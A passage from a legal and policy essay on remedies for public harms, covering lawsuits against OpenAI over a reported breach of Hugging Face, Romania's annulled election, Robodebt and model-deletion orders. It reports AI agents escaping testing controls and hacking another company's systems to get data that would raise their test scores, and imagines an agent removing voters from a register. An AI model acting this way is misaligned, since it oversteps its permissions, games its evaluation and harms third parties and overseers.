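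A voter whom the agent removed from the register resembles the rider, and a citizen whose only harm is living under the wrong government resembles the delayed traveller. An attorney general could try to sue on behalf of all of them. The public shares the right to an honest election at least as much as the right to use a road, but most nuisance cases have concerned roads, rivers, smoke and noise, so a court might hesitate to extend nuisance law to elections.

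A state can also sue on behalf of its people as *parens patriae*, or parent of the country. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), Georgia complained that fumes from smelters across its border were destroying forests and crops. The landowners could have brought their own claims, but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the state had a further interest in its land and air, independent of its citizens' property rights. The Supreme Court has since required states suing this way to show an interest apart from those of particular private parties. This requirement is close to the distinction between institutional harm and the losses of identifiable parties.

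The Court has also worried about double counting. In *Hawaii v. Standard Oil* (1972), Hawaii sought damages for harm to its general economy from an alleged price-fixing scheme. The Court rejected the claim, partly because much of that harm consisted of losses to consumers and businesses that could sue for themselves. A state that sought damages for the harm a corrupted register did to "the economy" would probably meet the same objection.

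A legislature can avoid much of this argument by naming a trustee. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, federal, state and tribal officials act as trustees for fish, birds, beaches and other natural resources, and a company that spills oil owes them damages. Nobody has to prove that they owned a particular animal. The trustees must spend the money on restoring the resources or acquiring equivalent ones, and cannot use it to cut taxes.

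Congress has named no such trustee for elections. Hunt tried to rely on an older doctrine, under which a state holds certain resources in trust for the public. The judge ruled that the doctrine imposes duties on the state and not on a private company, and this was the only claim Hunt could not rewrite.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They gained access to parts of the infrastructure that runs the company's services, according to the lawsuit described in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The agents were looking for data that would help them score better on their test. Hugging Face had to review more than 17,000 of their actions to understand and contain the breach.

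Hugging Face is an identifiable party with a loss of its own, and California's computer crime law allows the owner of a hacked system to claim compensation, but the company chose not to sue. According to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power, not cash, with which developers and researchers could build better defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote.

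Delangue gave his reasons in a CNN interview, summarised in the Russian news report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He thought cooperation mattered more than conflict, and that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for a long fight with a leading AI developer. Asked whether OpenAI had responded about the computing power, he said only that the two companies were having good talks.

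Delangue's request for $100 million was closer to a private party asking for a remedy for the public than to an ordinary claim for compensation. He did not present the sum as the cost of the breach to his company, and much of the benefit would go to other people. OpenAI had no legal duty to grant the request.

#### The nonprofit's lawsuit

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court for an injunction to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST does not seek damages. LASST argues that agents will probably escape again unless the court intervenes, and lists other incidents, including attacks on Australian government websites.

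As far as LASST knows, no AI agent has hacked it. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue OpenAI after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. He thought it was important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

LASST therefore needs an injury of its own. It says that the breach forced it to divert staff and money from its normal work to educate regulators and the public. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), holding that medical groups opposed to an abortion drug could not gain standing by spending money on research and public education about it.

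State courts do not have to follow that rule. LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private party sue over unlawful business conduct if it has lost money or property as a result. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that a doctors' association could meet this test because its staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy. The organisation must have spent the time on work it would have done even without a lawsuit. LASST has a decent argument that it meets the test, although OpenAI can reply that LASST exists to educate the public about dangerous technology.

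LASST is not asking for damages, partly because the same statute allows private claimants only injunctions and restitution. Restitution does not apply here because OpenAI took nothing from LASST that it could give back.

LASST must also show that OpenAI broke the computer crime law, which applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission. It relies on another California law, in force since January 2026, which prevents developers from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Removing that defence does not prove that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. According to Atkins (2026), LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and failed to stop them. The wording of the law that bars this defence may also be a difficulty. As reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026),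 it covers AI that allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff", and LASST is not the obvious victim of this breach.

OpenAI has called the breach a serious incident and says it has taken several steps in response, but it calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

#### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November 2026. State law authorises him to sue for the public, so he does not have to show that the hack harmed him. He alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor the testing of its models, and that this failure was both a public nuisance and a violation of the Unfair Competition Law. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped, and he describes the hack as one of 80 known incidents.

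OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what went wrong. It objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That objection may be a fair complaint about the attorney general's priorities, but it is a weak defence to a nuisance claim. A factory owner who pours waste into a river is responsible for it even if the factories upstream do the same.

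A better defence would be that the victims were particular companies, not the public. Hugging Face's costs are its own, and adding the losses from the other incidents would give only a sum of individual harms. The claim of public harm therefore has to rest on the danger. California Attorney General Bonta says in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release announcing the suit, that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments. This approach has an old precedent in English law, where courts treated a large store of gunpowder in a town as a public nuisance before any of it exploded, because the neighbours had a right not to live with the risk.

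The suit mainly aims to make OpenAI change how it operates, as the headline of the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) indicates. The Unfair Competition Law also allows the attorney general to seek restitution, civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and, since 2024, disgorgement.

The amount of money these remedies could produce is hard to estimate because it depends on how courts count violations. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000, a negligible sum for a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars. If each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face committed a separate violation, the penalty for that attack alone could reach $1.75 million. Courts have counted large numbers of violations in cases about misleading statements. In 2022, a California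 appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 statements. When an agent escapes, there is no obvious equivalent to a statement for courts to count.

Restitution would probably be small, since OpenAI did not take money from Hugging Face. Disgorgement is harder to estimate because OpenAI did not sell the results of the test, though one might count what it saved. If proper monitoring would have cost $6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million, a court could in theory take the other $5 million, but only if it treated savings as profit.

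#### Florida's lawsuit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, addicted minors and weakened users' ability to think critically. It also alleges that OpenAI knew about these dangers while advertising ChatGPT as safe.

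The state makes ten claims, including negligence and strict liability for a defective product. The last, for public nuisance, relies on the same conduct as the other nine. The attorney general defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health" and alleges that OpenAI has interfered with a public right to health, safety and peace. The state wants an injunction, money to abate the nuisance, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, and damages, including punitive damages.

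Most of the injuries in the complaint, such as a teenager's self-harm after talking to a chatbot, are harms to persons that together make up an aggregate harm. This makes nuisance an odd description of the wrong, but it does not mean that Florida should lose, because several of its claims do not depend on any public right.

The table compares the four responses. The last column shows who would receive any money or computing power.

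| Who | Harm complained of | What they want | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, without suing | The breach, as a problem for all AI developers | Records of the attack and $100 million of computing power | Developers and researchers |
| LASST | The danger of further breaches, and its own diverted staff and money | An injunction | Nobody |
| California | Danger to the public from unsafe testing | Court-ordered changes, with penalties, restitution and disgorgement also possible | Mostly public funds |
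| Florida | Injuries to ChatGPT's users and others, and to public health and safety | An injunction, penalties, damages and money for abatement | The state |

### The objection from the opioid cases

Critics of public nuisance law say it has no clear limits. They argue that if any widespread harm counts as interfering with a public right, a state can turn almost any dispute about a product into a nuisance case and avoid the ordinary requirements of tort law. Thousands of American state and local governments made public nuisance claims against companies that produced or sold opioid painkillers, and the companies agreed to settlements worth more than $50 billion in total.

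Oklahoma took Johnson & Johnson to trial over opioids, and in 2019 a judge ordered the company to pay $465 million, the estimated cost of one year of treatment and prevention programmes. He had first announced $572 million, but reduced it after finding an arithmetic error. Oklahoma's supreme court overturned the whole award in 2021. It held that the company had not interfered with a public right by selling a lawful product, that it had no control over the pills once other people had them, and that it might otherwise remain liable for decades. The court thought regulating such products was a job for the legislature.

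The Rhode Island Supreme Court had made a similar point in a 2008 case about lead paint. It said that a public right is more than the private rights of a large number of injured people added together. A child poisoned by lead paint at home has suffered a terrible injury, but the injury is to her private right rather than a public one.

Judges can limit nuisance claims without abandoning them. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it was dangerous. Making the paint would not have been enough to make them liable. The trial judge had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and making them safe. The appeal court restricted the fund to homes built before 1951, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, about a quarter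 of the original amount. The case also shows how uncertain the cost of such claims can be.

Much of the Oklahoma court's reasoning does not apply to California's suit over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was running the agents itself, on a test it had designed, and had not sold them to anyone, so it had far more control over them than a drug company has over pills it has already sold.

Florida's suit is more vulnerable because it concerns a lawful product and its users. In 2001, a Florida appeal court rejected a suit by Miami-Dade County against gun makers as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. OpenAI could make the same argument about chatbots. Florida could reply that OpenAI, unlike a gun maker, can still change its product after people subscribe, because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's systems. That reply answers the point about control, but not the Rhode Island court's point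 about private injuries.

Nuisance law applies more easily to the corrupted register than to opioids or lead paint, because the harm is plainly to something public. The earlier worry about officials silencing their critics also applies here, so courts would have to require something like a false register or a blocked vote before finding a nuisance.

### How to price a public loss

If the state wins damages, a court has to put a figure on something with no market price. Environmental lawyers have the most experience with this. Natural-resource damages are what a polluter owes the public for harm to wildlife, water and land, in addition to cleanup costs and compensation for the losses of fishermen and hotels.

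On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Few Americans would ever visit the polluted coast, but many cared about it. Economists use the term "passive-use value" for the value people place on something they do not use. For example, someone in Ohio might want Alaska's sea otters to survive even if she never expects to see one.

The state of Alaska hired a team led by the economist Richard Carson to estimate this value by contingent valuation, which means asking people what they would pay. Interviewers visited 1,043 households across the country. They described the spill and a programme of escort ships that would prevent another one over the next ten years, then asked whether the household would vote for the programme if it meant paying a one-time tax of a given amount. The amount varied between households, which allowed the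 researchers to estimate that about half would pay $31. Multiplying $31 by roughly 91 million households gave a total of $2.8 billion.

That figure uses the median, the amount that half of households would pay. A few households would pay much more, which raises the average. In the researchers' later analysis, published in 2003, the average was about $79 per household, or $7.2 billion in total. The average is the usual measure of the whole loss, but it depends heavily on the most generous answers, and Alaska's team chose the more cautious figure.

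Exxon settled in 1991, before the team finished its report. It agreed to pay the federal and Alaskan governments $900 million over ten years for the damage to natural resources. That was less than a third of the lower estimate.

Exxon also paid for research into the weaknesses of such surveys. In one experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. People offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If the answers measured the value of the birds, people should have offered much more to save 200,000 than to save 2,000. The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman concluded that people were expressing general approval of a good cause, and that having no number would be better than using one from a survey like this.

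In 1993, a US government panel led by two Nobel laureates, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, reported that a careful survey could produce a figure reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point. It recommended in-person interviews, a yes-or-no vote on a specific programme, a reminder that paying would leave the household less to spend on other things, and a check that people would pay more to prevent more damage.

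The dispute resumed after April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil leak in the Gulf of Mexico. In a 2017 study, Richard Bishop and colleagues found that households would pay an average of at least $153 to prevent another such spill, or $17.2 billion across about 113 million households. Households that heard about a shorter list of injuries would pay $136. The survey therefore passed the panel's check, although critics can fairly ask whether a $17 difference is large enough.

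The oil company BP did not pay that estimate. Under a $20.8 billion settlement that a court approved in 2016, it owed up to $8.8 billion for natural resources, and the trustees based their claim mainly on what restoration would require. Another $5.5 billion was a civil penalty under the Clean Water Act, which sets a maximum for each barrel spilled. The court had found that 3.19 million barrels entered the Gulf, so the penalty came to about $1,700 a barrel and could be calculated without a survey.

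A similar survey about the corrupted register would face a further problem, because an attack on an election usually helps somebody. Suppose the attack put in office a candidate supported by 40% of a country's 40 million voters. If those supporters would pay nothing to prevent the attack and the other 60% would each pay $50, the average is $30 and the total is $1.2 billion. If the attack had helped a less popular candidate, more people would have wanted to prevent it and the total would have been higher, even though the register was just as corrupted.

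Asking what people would pay to prevent a harm is also different from asking what they would accept to put up with it. A pensioner with $200 in savings cannot offer more than $200 to prevent the attack, but she could refuse $10,000 to put up with it. Compensation depends on what she would accept. The Arrow and Solow panel nevertheless recommended asking what people would pay, because their answers to that question are lower and more reliable. For an election, that question also gives rich voters' answers more weight than poor voters', which seems particularly inappropriate when each has one vote.

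So a court could not use a survey to determine what sum would compensate the country. A survey might still help deter harm, because a court that refuses to estimate the loss in effect prices it at zero. But a fixed penalty would also deter harm, with less argument. If a law charged $5,000 for every eligible voter wrongly removed, the developer of an agent that removed 80,000 would owe $400 million. The legislature would have chosen the $5,000 somewhat arbitrarily, as it did with the price of a barrel, but the developer would know the figure in advance.

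### Awards for damage to public life

Some courts and governments have demanded money for damage to public life without trying to measure it. On 8 January 2023, supporters of Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed the congress, the supreme court and the presidential palace in Brasília. From September 2023 onwards, the supreme court convicted rioters and ordered them to pay at least 30 million reais, about $6 million, in "collective moral damages". Brazilian law uses this term for an injury to the values or rights of a community, which is separate from the physical damage to the buildings.

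The rioters jointly owe a single sum of 30 million reais. If 600 of them shared it equally, each would pay 50,000 reais. Divided among Brazil's 203 million people, it would come to about 15 centavos each, or three American cents. The court instead directed the money to a public fund, created by a 1985 law, that pays for repairing harm to shared interests such as the environment and cultural heritage.

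The court did not explain how 30 million reais corresponds to the harm done to Brazilian democracy, and probably could not have. The award makes more sense as a declaration that the attack wronged the whole country, with a sum large enough for the rioters to notice. Public prosecutors can request collective damages in the criminal case itself, which also solves the problem of standing.

Costa Rica obtained a settlement for what its lawyers called social damage. The French telecommunications company Alcatel had bribed officials to win contracts from the state-owned telephone and electricity company. The attorney general's office claimed compensation for the nation's loss of prestige, and in January 2010 Alcatel, by then part of Alcatel-Lucent, agreed to pay the state $10 million.

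This was a negotiated figure, so it does not show how a court would have measured prestige. It was also less than half of Alcatel's profit from the Costa Rican contracts, which the US Department of Justice put at $23 million or more, so on its own the payment would have left the bribery profitable. Alcatel-Lucent paid a further $137 million to the American authorities that December over bribery in several countries, but none of it was compensation for Costa Rica. The state-owned company asked an American judge to recognise it as a victim, but the judge refused, largely because its own officials had been so involved in the corruption.

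The International Criminal Court took a different approach in the case of Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi. He belonged to an armed group that occupied Timbuktu, Mali, in 2012, and directed attacks on nine mausoleums and a mosque there. In August 2017, the Court held him liable for €2.7 million in reparations: €97,000 for damage to the buildings, €2.12 million for economic loss and €483,000 for moral harm. Most of the money was for the people of Timbuktu as a community, through projects such as protecting the sites and helping the local economy recover. People whose livelihoods depended entirely on the buildings, or whose ancestors' graves he had damaged, could also receive individual payments.

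The judges found that the attack had also harmed Mali and the international community, because the buildings were part of the world's cultural heritage. They awarded one euro to Mali and one to UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, on behalf of the international community. An award of one euro does not imply that anyone has measured the loss, and it leaves the rest of the money for people who can use it, but it does not deter anyone.

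Al Mahdi could not pay even the €2.7 million, so the Court asked its Trust Fund for Victims, which relies largely on government donations, to raise the money. Representatives of Mali and UNESCO received one symbolic euro each at a ceremony in Bamako in March 2021.

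## Restitution and restoration

Local masons finished rebuilding the mausoleums of Timbuktu in 2015, two years before the International Criminal Court decided what Al Mahdi owed for destroying them. They worked from old photographs, the remains of the walls and their own knowledge of the craft. They could rebuild without knowing what the loss was worth, which the judges struggled to determine.

Restoration returns a damaged thing to its earlier condition, so it avoids the hardest problem with compensation, which is putting a price on the loss. Somebody still has to pay for the work, but checking a bill for the mud bricks and labour needed to rebuild a shrine is much easier than valuing the shrine. Restitution, which gives back what somebody took, doesn't need a price either. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, list restitution separately from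 compensation among the possible outcomes of a complaint about AI. They argue that AI laws concentrate on preventing harm and do too little for people whom AI has already harmed.

### Giving back what was taken

Restitution works best when the thing still exists and has a clear owner. In May 2021, the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, to criminals who had locked its computers. A month later, investigators seized 63.7 of the coins, 85% of the total, but the price of bitcoin had fallen, so they were worth only $2.3 million. The seizure was a good result as restitution, though it would have compensated the company for only about half its loss.

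Copied data is harder to give back. If an AI agent copies a hospital's patient list, the hospital still has the list, so returning the copy does not help. The patients have lost control over who knows about their illnesses. The nearest remedy is to destroy every unauthorized copy, but nobody can prove that none remain. After a hacker stole pupils' records from the education software company PowerSchool in December 2024, the company paid a ransom and watched a video that appeared to show the thief deleting the data. In May 2025, extortionists used the same data to demand money from school districts.

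A court can occasionally restore an elected office to the candidate who should have won it. In a 1993 race for the Pennsylvania state senate, Bruce Marks led William Stinson by 564 votes on the voting machines, but Stinson won the absentee ballots 1,391 to 366 and the election by 461 votes. A federal judge found that Stinson's campaign had obtained absentee votes illegally and that Marks would have won without the fraud. Marks took the seat in 1994 without a new vote.

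This worked because the judge could determine who would have won. In the hospital-and-register example, the voters the agent removed from the register never cast ballots, so a recount could not recover their votes and the country would have to vote again.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania voted again after its Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had reported no campaign spending, came first in the first round on 24 November with 22.9% of the vote. A poll three weeks earlier had put him at 1%, according to Observator News' *A reuşit "Regele TikTokului" din România să influenţeze alegerile prezidenţiale din 2024?*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

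The Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the president declassified intelligence reports about an online campaign in Georgescu's favour. On 6 December, two days before the run-off and with Romanians abroad already voting, the Court unanimously annulled the whole election.

*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) reports that the Court annulled the election because it found that the campaign had secretly used digital technologies and AI, exploited social media algorithms, left required labels off its advertising and used undeclared money. In the Court's view, this had misinformed voters and given the candidates unequal chances.

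#### The evidence

The Court did not claim that anyone had miscounted the votes. In Swissinfo's *What Romania’s election turmoil reveals about TikTok’s political influence*, Septimius Pârvu of the Romanian think tank Expert Forum agrees that election-day fraud does not explain the result. The evidence of hidden money is stronger. Swissinfo reports that Georgescu's TikTok campaign probably cost millions of euros. The authorities allege that one cryptocurrency trader spent nearly $1 million on the platform to support Georgescu. The trader says he simply enjoyed giving money to people on TikTok and happened to support Georgescu too. Observator News reported in February 2026 that prosecutors had not formally charged him.

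The evidence about fake accounts is less clear. TikTok removed a network of 27,217 of them, and President Nicușor Dan, who won the new election, mentioned such a network when explaining the annulment in November 2026. But ODIHR's *Romania Repeat Presidential Election 4 and 18 May 2025* (2025), the final report of an international observer mission, quotes TikTok as finding that the network mostly promoted AUR, a party with its own candidate, and Georgescu to a smaller extent.

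The role of AI is the least clear. Neither Dobrescu's summary of the ruling nor the one in the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) identifies an AI system that the campaign used or estimates how many votes it changed. The Constitutional Court may have been referring partly to TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which is a kind of AI.

According to Fakti.bg's *Romania’s presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence*, Dan denied that Russian influence was the Court's legal reason for annulling the election. ADZ's *Basis der Wahlannullierung vor Journalisten erklärt* reports that he clarified the same day that Russia had tried to manipulate the vote. Pârvu has no doubt that Russia interfered, but says nobody yet knows how much of the illegal support was Russian and how much Romanian.

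#### The legal standard

The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) argues that a court should annul an election only if irregularities may have changed the outcome. It does not require proof that they did, because that would be too hard to provide. A court that acts on its own initiative, as Romania's did, has to explain what evidence convinced it. The Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, did not judge the facts of the Romanian case.

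This standard may be easier to meet when the result is close. In Romania, fewer than 3,000 votes separated the second and third candidates, so even a weak online campaign could have changed who reached the run-off. But the Commission points out that the effect of a dishonest campaign is much harder to estimate than that of lost ballots or double voting, which officials can often count.

The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint mainly because the right to free elections he relied on covers elections to a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of one. The court did not decide whether the annulment was justified.

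#### The new vote

Romanians voted again in May 2025. The electoral bureau had barred Georgescu from standing, and in the second round Dan beat AUR's leader, George Simion, with 53.6% of the vote. Turnout was 64.7%, up 11.5 points from the first round two weeks earlier, according to Fondation Robert Schuman's *Nicusor Dan wins the presidential election in Romania* (2025).

Ionescu (2026), in *Tutianu*, cites the head of the electoral authority as saying that the annulled election cost €147 million and the new one €161 million. The new election therefore cost about €8.50 for each of the 19 million people on the register.

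The new vote gave Romania a president whom a majority of voters had chosen in a well-organised count, but it did much less to repair the campaign. ODIHR found that fake online activity continued in 2025 and affected both candidates in the run-off, and Pârvu says that other parties have started copying the methods used for Georgescu. The two million people who voted for Georgescu could not vote for him again. The Venice Commission observes that a new election is never a true repetition, because circumstances have changed.

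#### The dispute over trust

The Constitutional Court said it wanted to restore citizens' confidence in democracy. Its president, Simina Tănăsescu, argues in Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* that the Court could not have established the violation of voters' rights any earlier. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Romania’s election crisis* calls the annulment the least undemocratic way to limit the damage. Letting the run-off go ahead would also have damaged trust among those who thought hidden money had put Georgescu in it.

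Critics think the annulment made things worse. APADOR-CH's *the 2024 cancellation of the Romanian presidential elections violated several democratic standards* objects that nobody could appeal it. EPDE's *Preliminary Report on the Observation of the 2025 Presidential Elections*, by domestic observers, says voters never got a sufficient explanation. In Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026), the political scientist Sergiu Mișcoiu says that Romanians used to distrust mainly parties, parliament and the government, but after the annulment the distrust spread to the Constitutional Court and the bodies that run elections. The damage may also have crossed borders. Sandbu's *The “Romanian Scenario” as a Security Risk* (2026) traces how people turned the annulment into a conspiracy theory and applied it to election disputes elsewhere in Europe.

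These are the judgements of informed people, not measurements, and nobody can observe how much Romanians would have trusted the election if the Court had not annulled it. The most convincing criticism is that the authorities did not fully explain what happened. Dan promised a full report, but two years after the annulment Adevărul found that he had still not published it and that each side had invented its own version. The Court could have ordered the same new vote, and the authorities could then have published an account of the evidence.

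### Refunds and repairs after Robodebt

When a faulty automated system makes thousands of wrong decisions, a government can reopen them. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare payments with tax records to find people who had received too much. The software was far simpler than modern AI, and its main fault was that it averaged people's income over the year.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and failed to report it, and she would receive a demand for money she did not owe.

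The Australian government unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people, and 381,000 of them paid A$751 million. In a 2019 court case, it conceded that income averaging alone could not establish a debt. It then cancelled the debts and made restitution by refunding what people had paid. A 2021 class action settlement added A$112 million, mainly to compensate people for the years they had been without their money. This came to less than A$300 for each person who had paid, even before legal costs were deducted. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

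None of these payments fixed the administrative arrangements that had let the scheme continue. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in individual cases that the method was unlawful. The department did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and the tribunal did not publish the rulings. The department kept using the method on everyone else. If the government had refunded every dollar and left those arrangements unchanged, the next unlawful scheme could have lasted just as long.

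The Royal Commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme made 57 recommendations in 2023. The next year, a new appeals tribunal replaced the old one, and parliament brought back a council that monitors how well the appeals system works. It is too early to know whether officials will respond differently to the next ruling against them. Neither a refund nor a better tribunal can put right the deaths of two men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and whose mothers spoke to the Commission.

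Reopening the Robodebt cases was fairly easy because the software had made the same mistake in each, so a single legal argument undermined them all. An AI model that weighs hundreds of facts about each person might be wrong in 40,000 of 400,000 cases for many different reasons. If each review took an official two hours, checking all 400,000 cases would take 800,000 hours, or about a year's work for 500 officials. People could ask for a review themselves, but Pi and Proctor point out that many do not know that an AI system was involved. The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but this helps only those who know that such a system was used.

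### Whether trust returns

A repaired institution may still not be trusted, and the evidence on how long distrust lasts is thin. Gallup asks about 1,000 American adults each year how much confidence they have in banks. The share with a great deal or quite a lot fell from 41% in 2007 to 21% in 2012, after the financial crisis. It recovered to 38% in 2020, then dropped to 26% by 2023. Deposit insurance protected every insured depositor throughout, so covering people's losses was evidently not enough to preserve their confidence. But Gallup surveys different people each time, and many other events in those 16 years could have affected the results.

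Average approval of an institution can also stay steady while opposing groups diverge. Gallup found that 62% of Americans approved of the Supreme Court shortly before the 2000 election and 59% did in January 2001, a month after it stopped the Florida recount. Over the same period, approval rose from 60% to 80% among Republicans and fell from 70% to 42% among Democrats. A similar change in Romania might not show up in a poll that reported only the national average.

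People's behaviour may be more informative than their answers to pollsters. In a 2016 paper, Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk examined emergency calls in Milwaukee before and after a newspaper reported that police officers had beaten an unarmed man, Frank Jude. They estimated that residents made 22,200 fewer calls over roughly the following year, with the largest fall in Black neighbourhoods. Michael Zoorob replied in 2020 that the effect was not statistically significant without one unusual week at the end of the period. The original researchers defended their finding, but it is less certain than it first appeared.

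Explaining that nothing went wrong may not help much either. Nicolas Berlinski and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment on more than 4,000 Americans after the 2018 elections. Participants who read unfounded claims of voter fraud became less confident in elections, and fact-checks did not measurably reverse the effect. The experiment measured confidence within a single survey, so it does not show how long the effect lasted. It also tested only corrections of false claims, and evidence that officials have fixed a real fault might work better. None of these studies compared a repaired institution with a similar unrepaired one.

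### Deleting models and data

A court or regulator can order a company to destroy what it built through wrongdoing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did this to the photo app company Everalbum in 2021. Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without properly asking them, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC made it delete the photos and the models it had trained on them. If it had deleted only the photos, the company could have kept profiting from the models.

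Deleting a model resembles disgorgement, which California wants from OpenAI, except that the company gives up the model instead of money. Nobody has to work out what the model is worth. But deletion only stops future gains. If the company has already earned $30 million from the model, a regulator would need a separate order to take that money.

Deletion also leaves past effects in place. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that false matches led staff to follow, search or accuse customers. One of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. In 2023, Rite Aid agreed to delete the images and the algorithms it had developed from them, and to stop using such systems for five years. The agreement protected later customers but provided nothing for the girl. In late 2019, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete Facebook users' data and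 any algorithms derived from it, but the company had closed the year before, and the American election it had worked on had taken place three years earlier.

Companies have usually accepted these orders in settlements, so judges have had little chance to decide how far the power goes. One difficult question would be whether the penalty is proportionate. If a developer spent $100 million training a model on 10 million photos and 1,000 of them were unlawful, destroying the model would be a very large penalty for 0.01% of its data. The 2025 settlement between book authors and the AI company Anthropic was narrower. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but it kept its models. The judge had already ruled that training on books could be lawful, and that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

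"Unlearning" methods try to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model, but they are not yet reliable enough to count as restoration. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several on language models and found that the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a routine way to save memory.

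Deleting the agent's model, even perfectly, might prevent another attack, but it would not repair the corrupted register or restore the voters removed from it.

### What restoration requires

To restore something, people have to know what it was like before. The masons in Timbuktu had photographs, and the Australian government had records of who had paid what. Whoever does the restoring also needs the power to do it and enough acceptance that others will respect the result. Romania's Court could order a new election because officials obeyed it, although many voters disagreed. Finally, the effects must still be reversible. A government that cancels a debt years later cannot bring back someone who died because of it.

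Suppose the agent removes 80,000 of 40 million names from the electoral register ten days before the vote, and the commission has an intact three-week-old backup. Staff can find the missing names by comparing the two lists, but they also have to re-enter perhaps 15,000 legitimate changes made since the backup, such as deaths and new addresses, from the original forms. If they finish before polling day, everyone can vote and the restoration is nearly complete. The commission has spent some money, and the main remaining risk is that people who heard about the attack will not trust the list.

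If the commission discovers the attack only after the vote, the backup can restore the register but not the election. The commission can still use it as evidence that the agent removed 80,000 people. If the winner led by 30,000 votes, that gives a court a much firmer reason to order a new election than Romania's court had. The new election would settle who governs from then on. Courts would probably leave most of the wrong government's acts in force, and with them some effects of the attack, because many legal systems treat decisions as valid if the officials who made them appeared to hold office lawfully. Otherwise every tax bill and appointment from those months would be in doubt.

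Without a backup, the commission would have to rebuild the list from identity records, tax files and old printed registers. If it got 99.5% of 40 million entries right, 200,000 would still be wrong, which is more than the agent removed. The errors would probably be most common among people who move often, such as students and poorer tenants.

The commission may not need the old list, however. North Dakota has no voter registration, and its voters prove their identity and address at the polling station. A country that had lost its register could do something similar, or let people whose names were missing cast ballots that officials checked before counting. This would restore the register's function, even though nobody could reconstruct the register. It would work less well for people without documents and need a few weeks of preparation, so the commission might have to postpone the vote.

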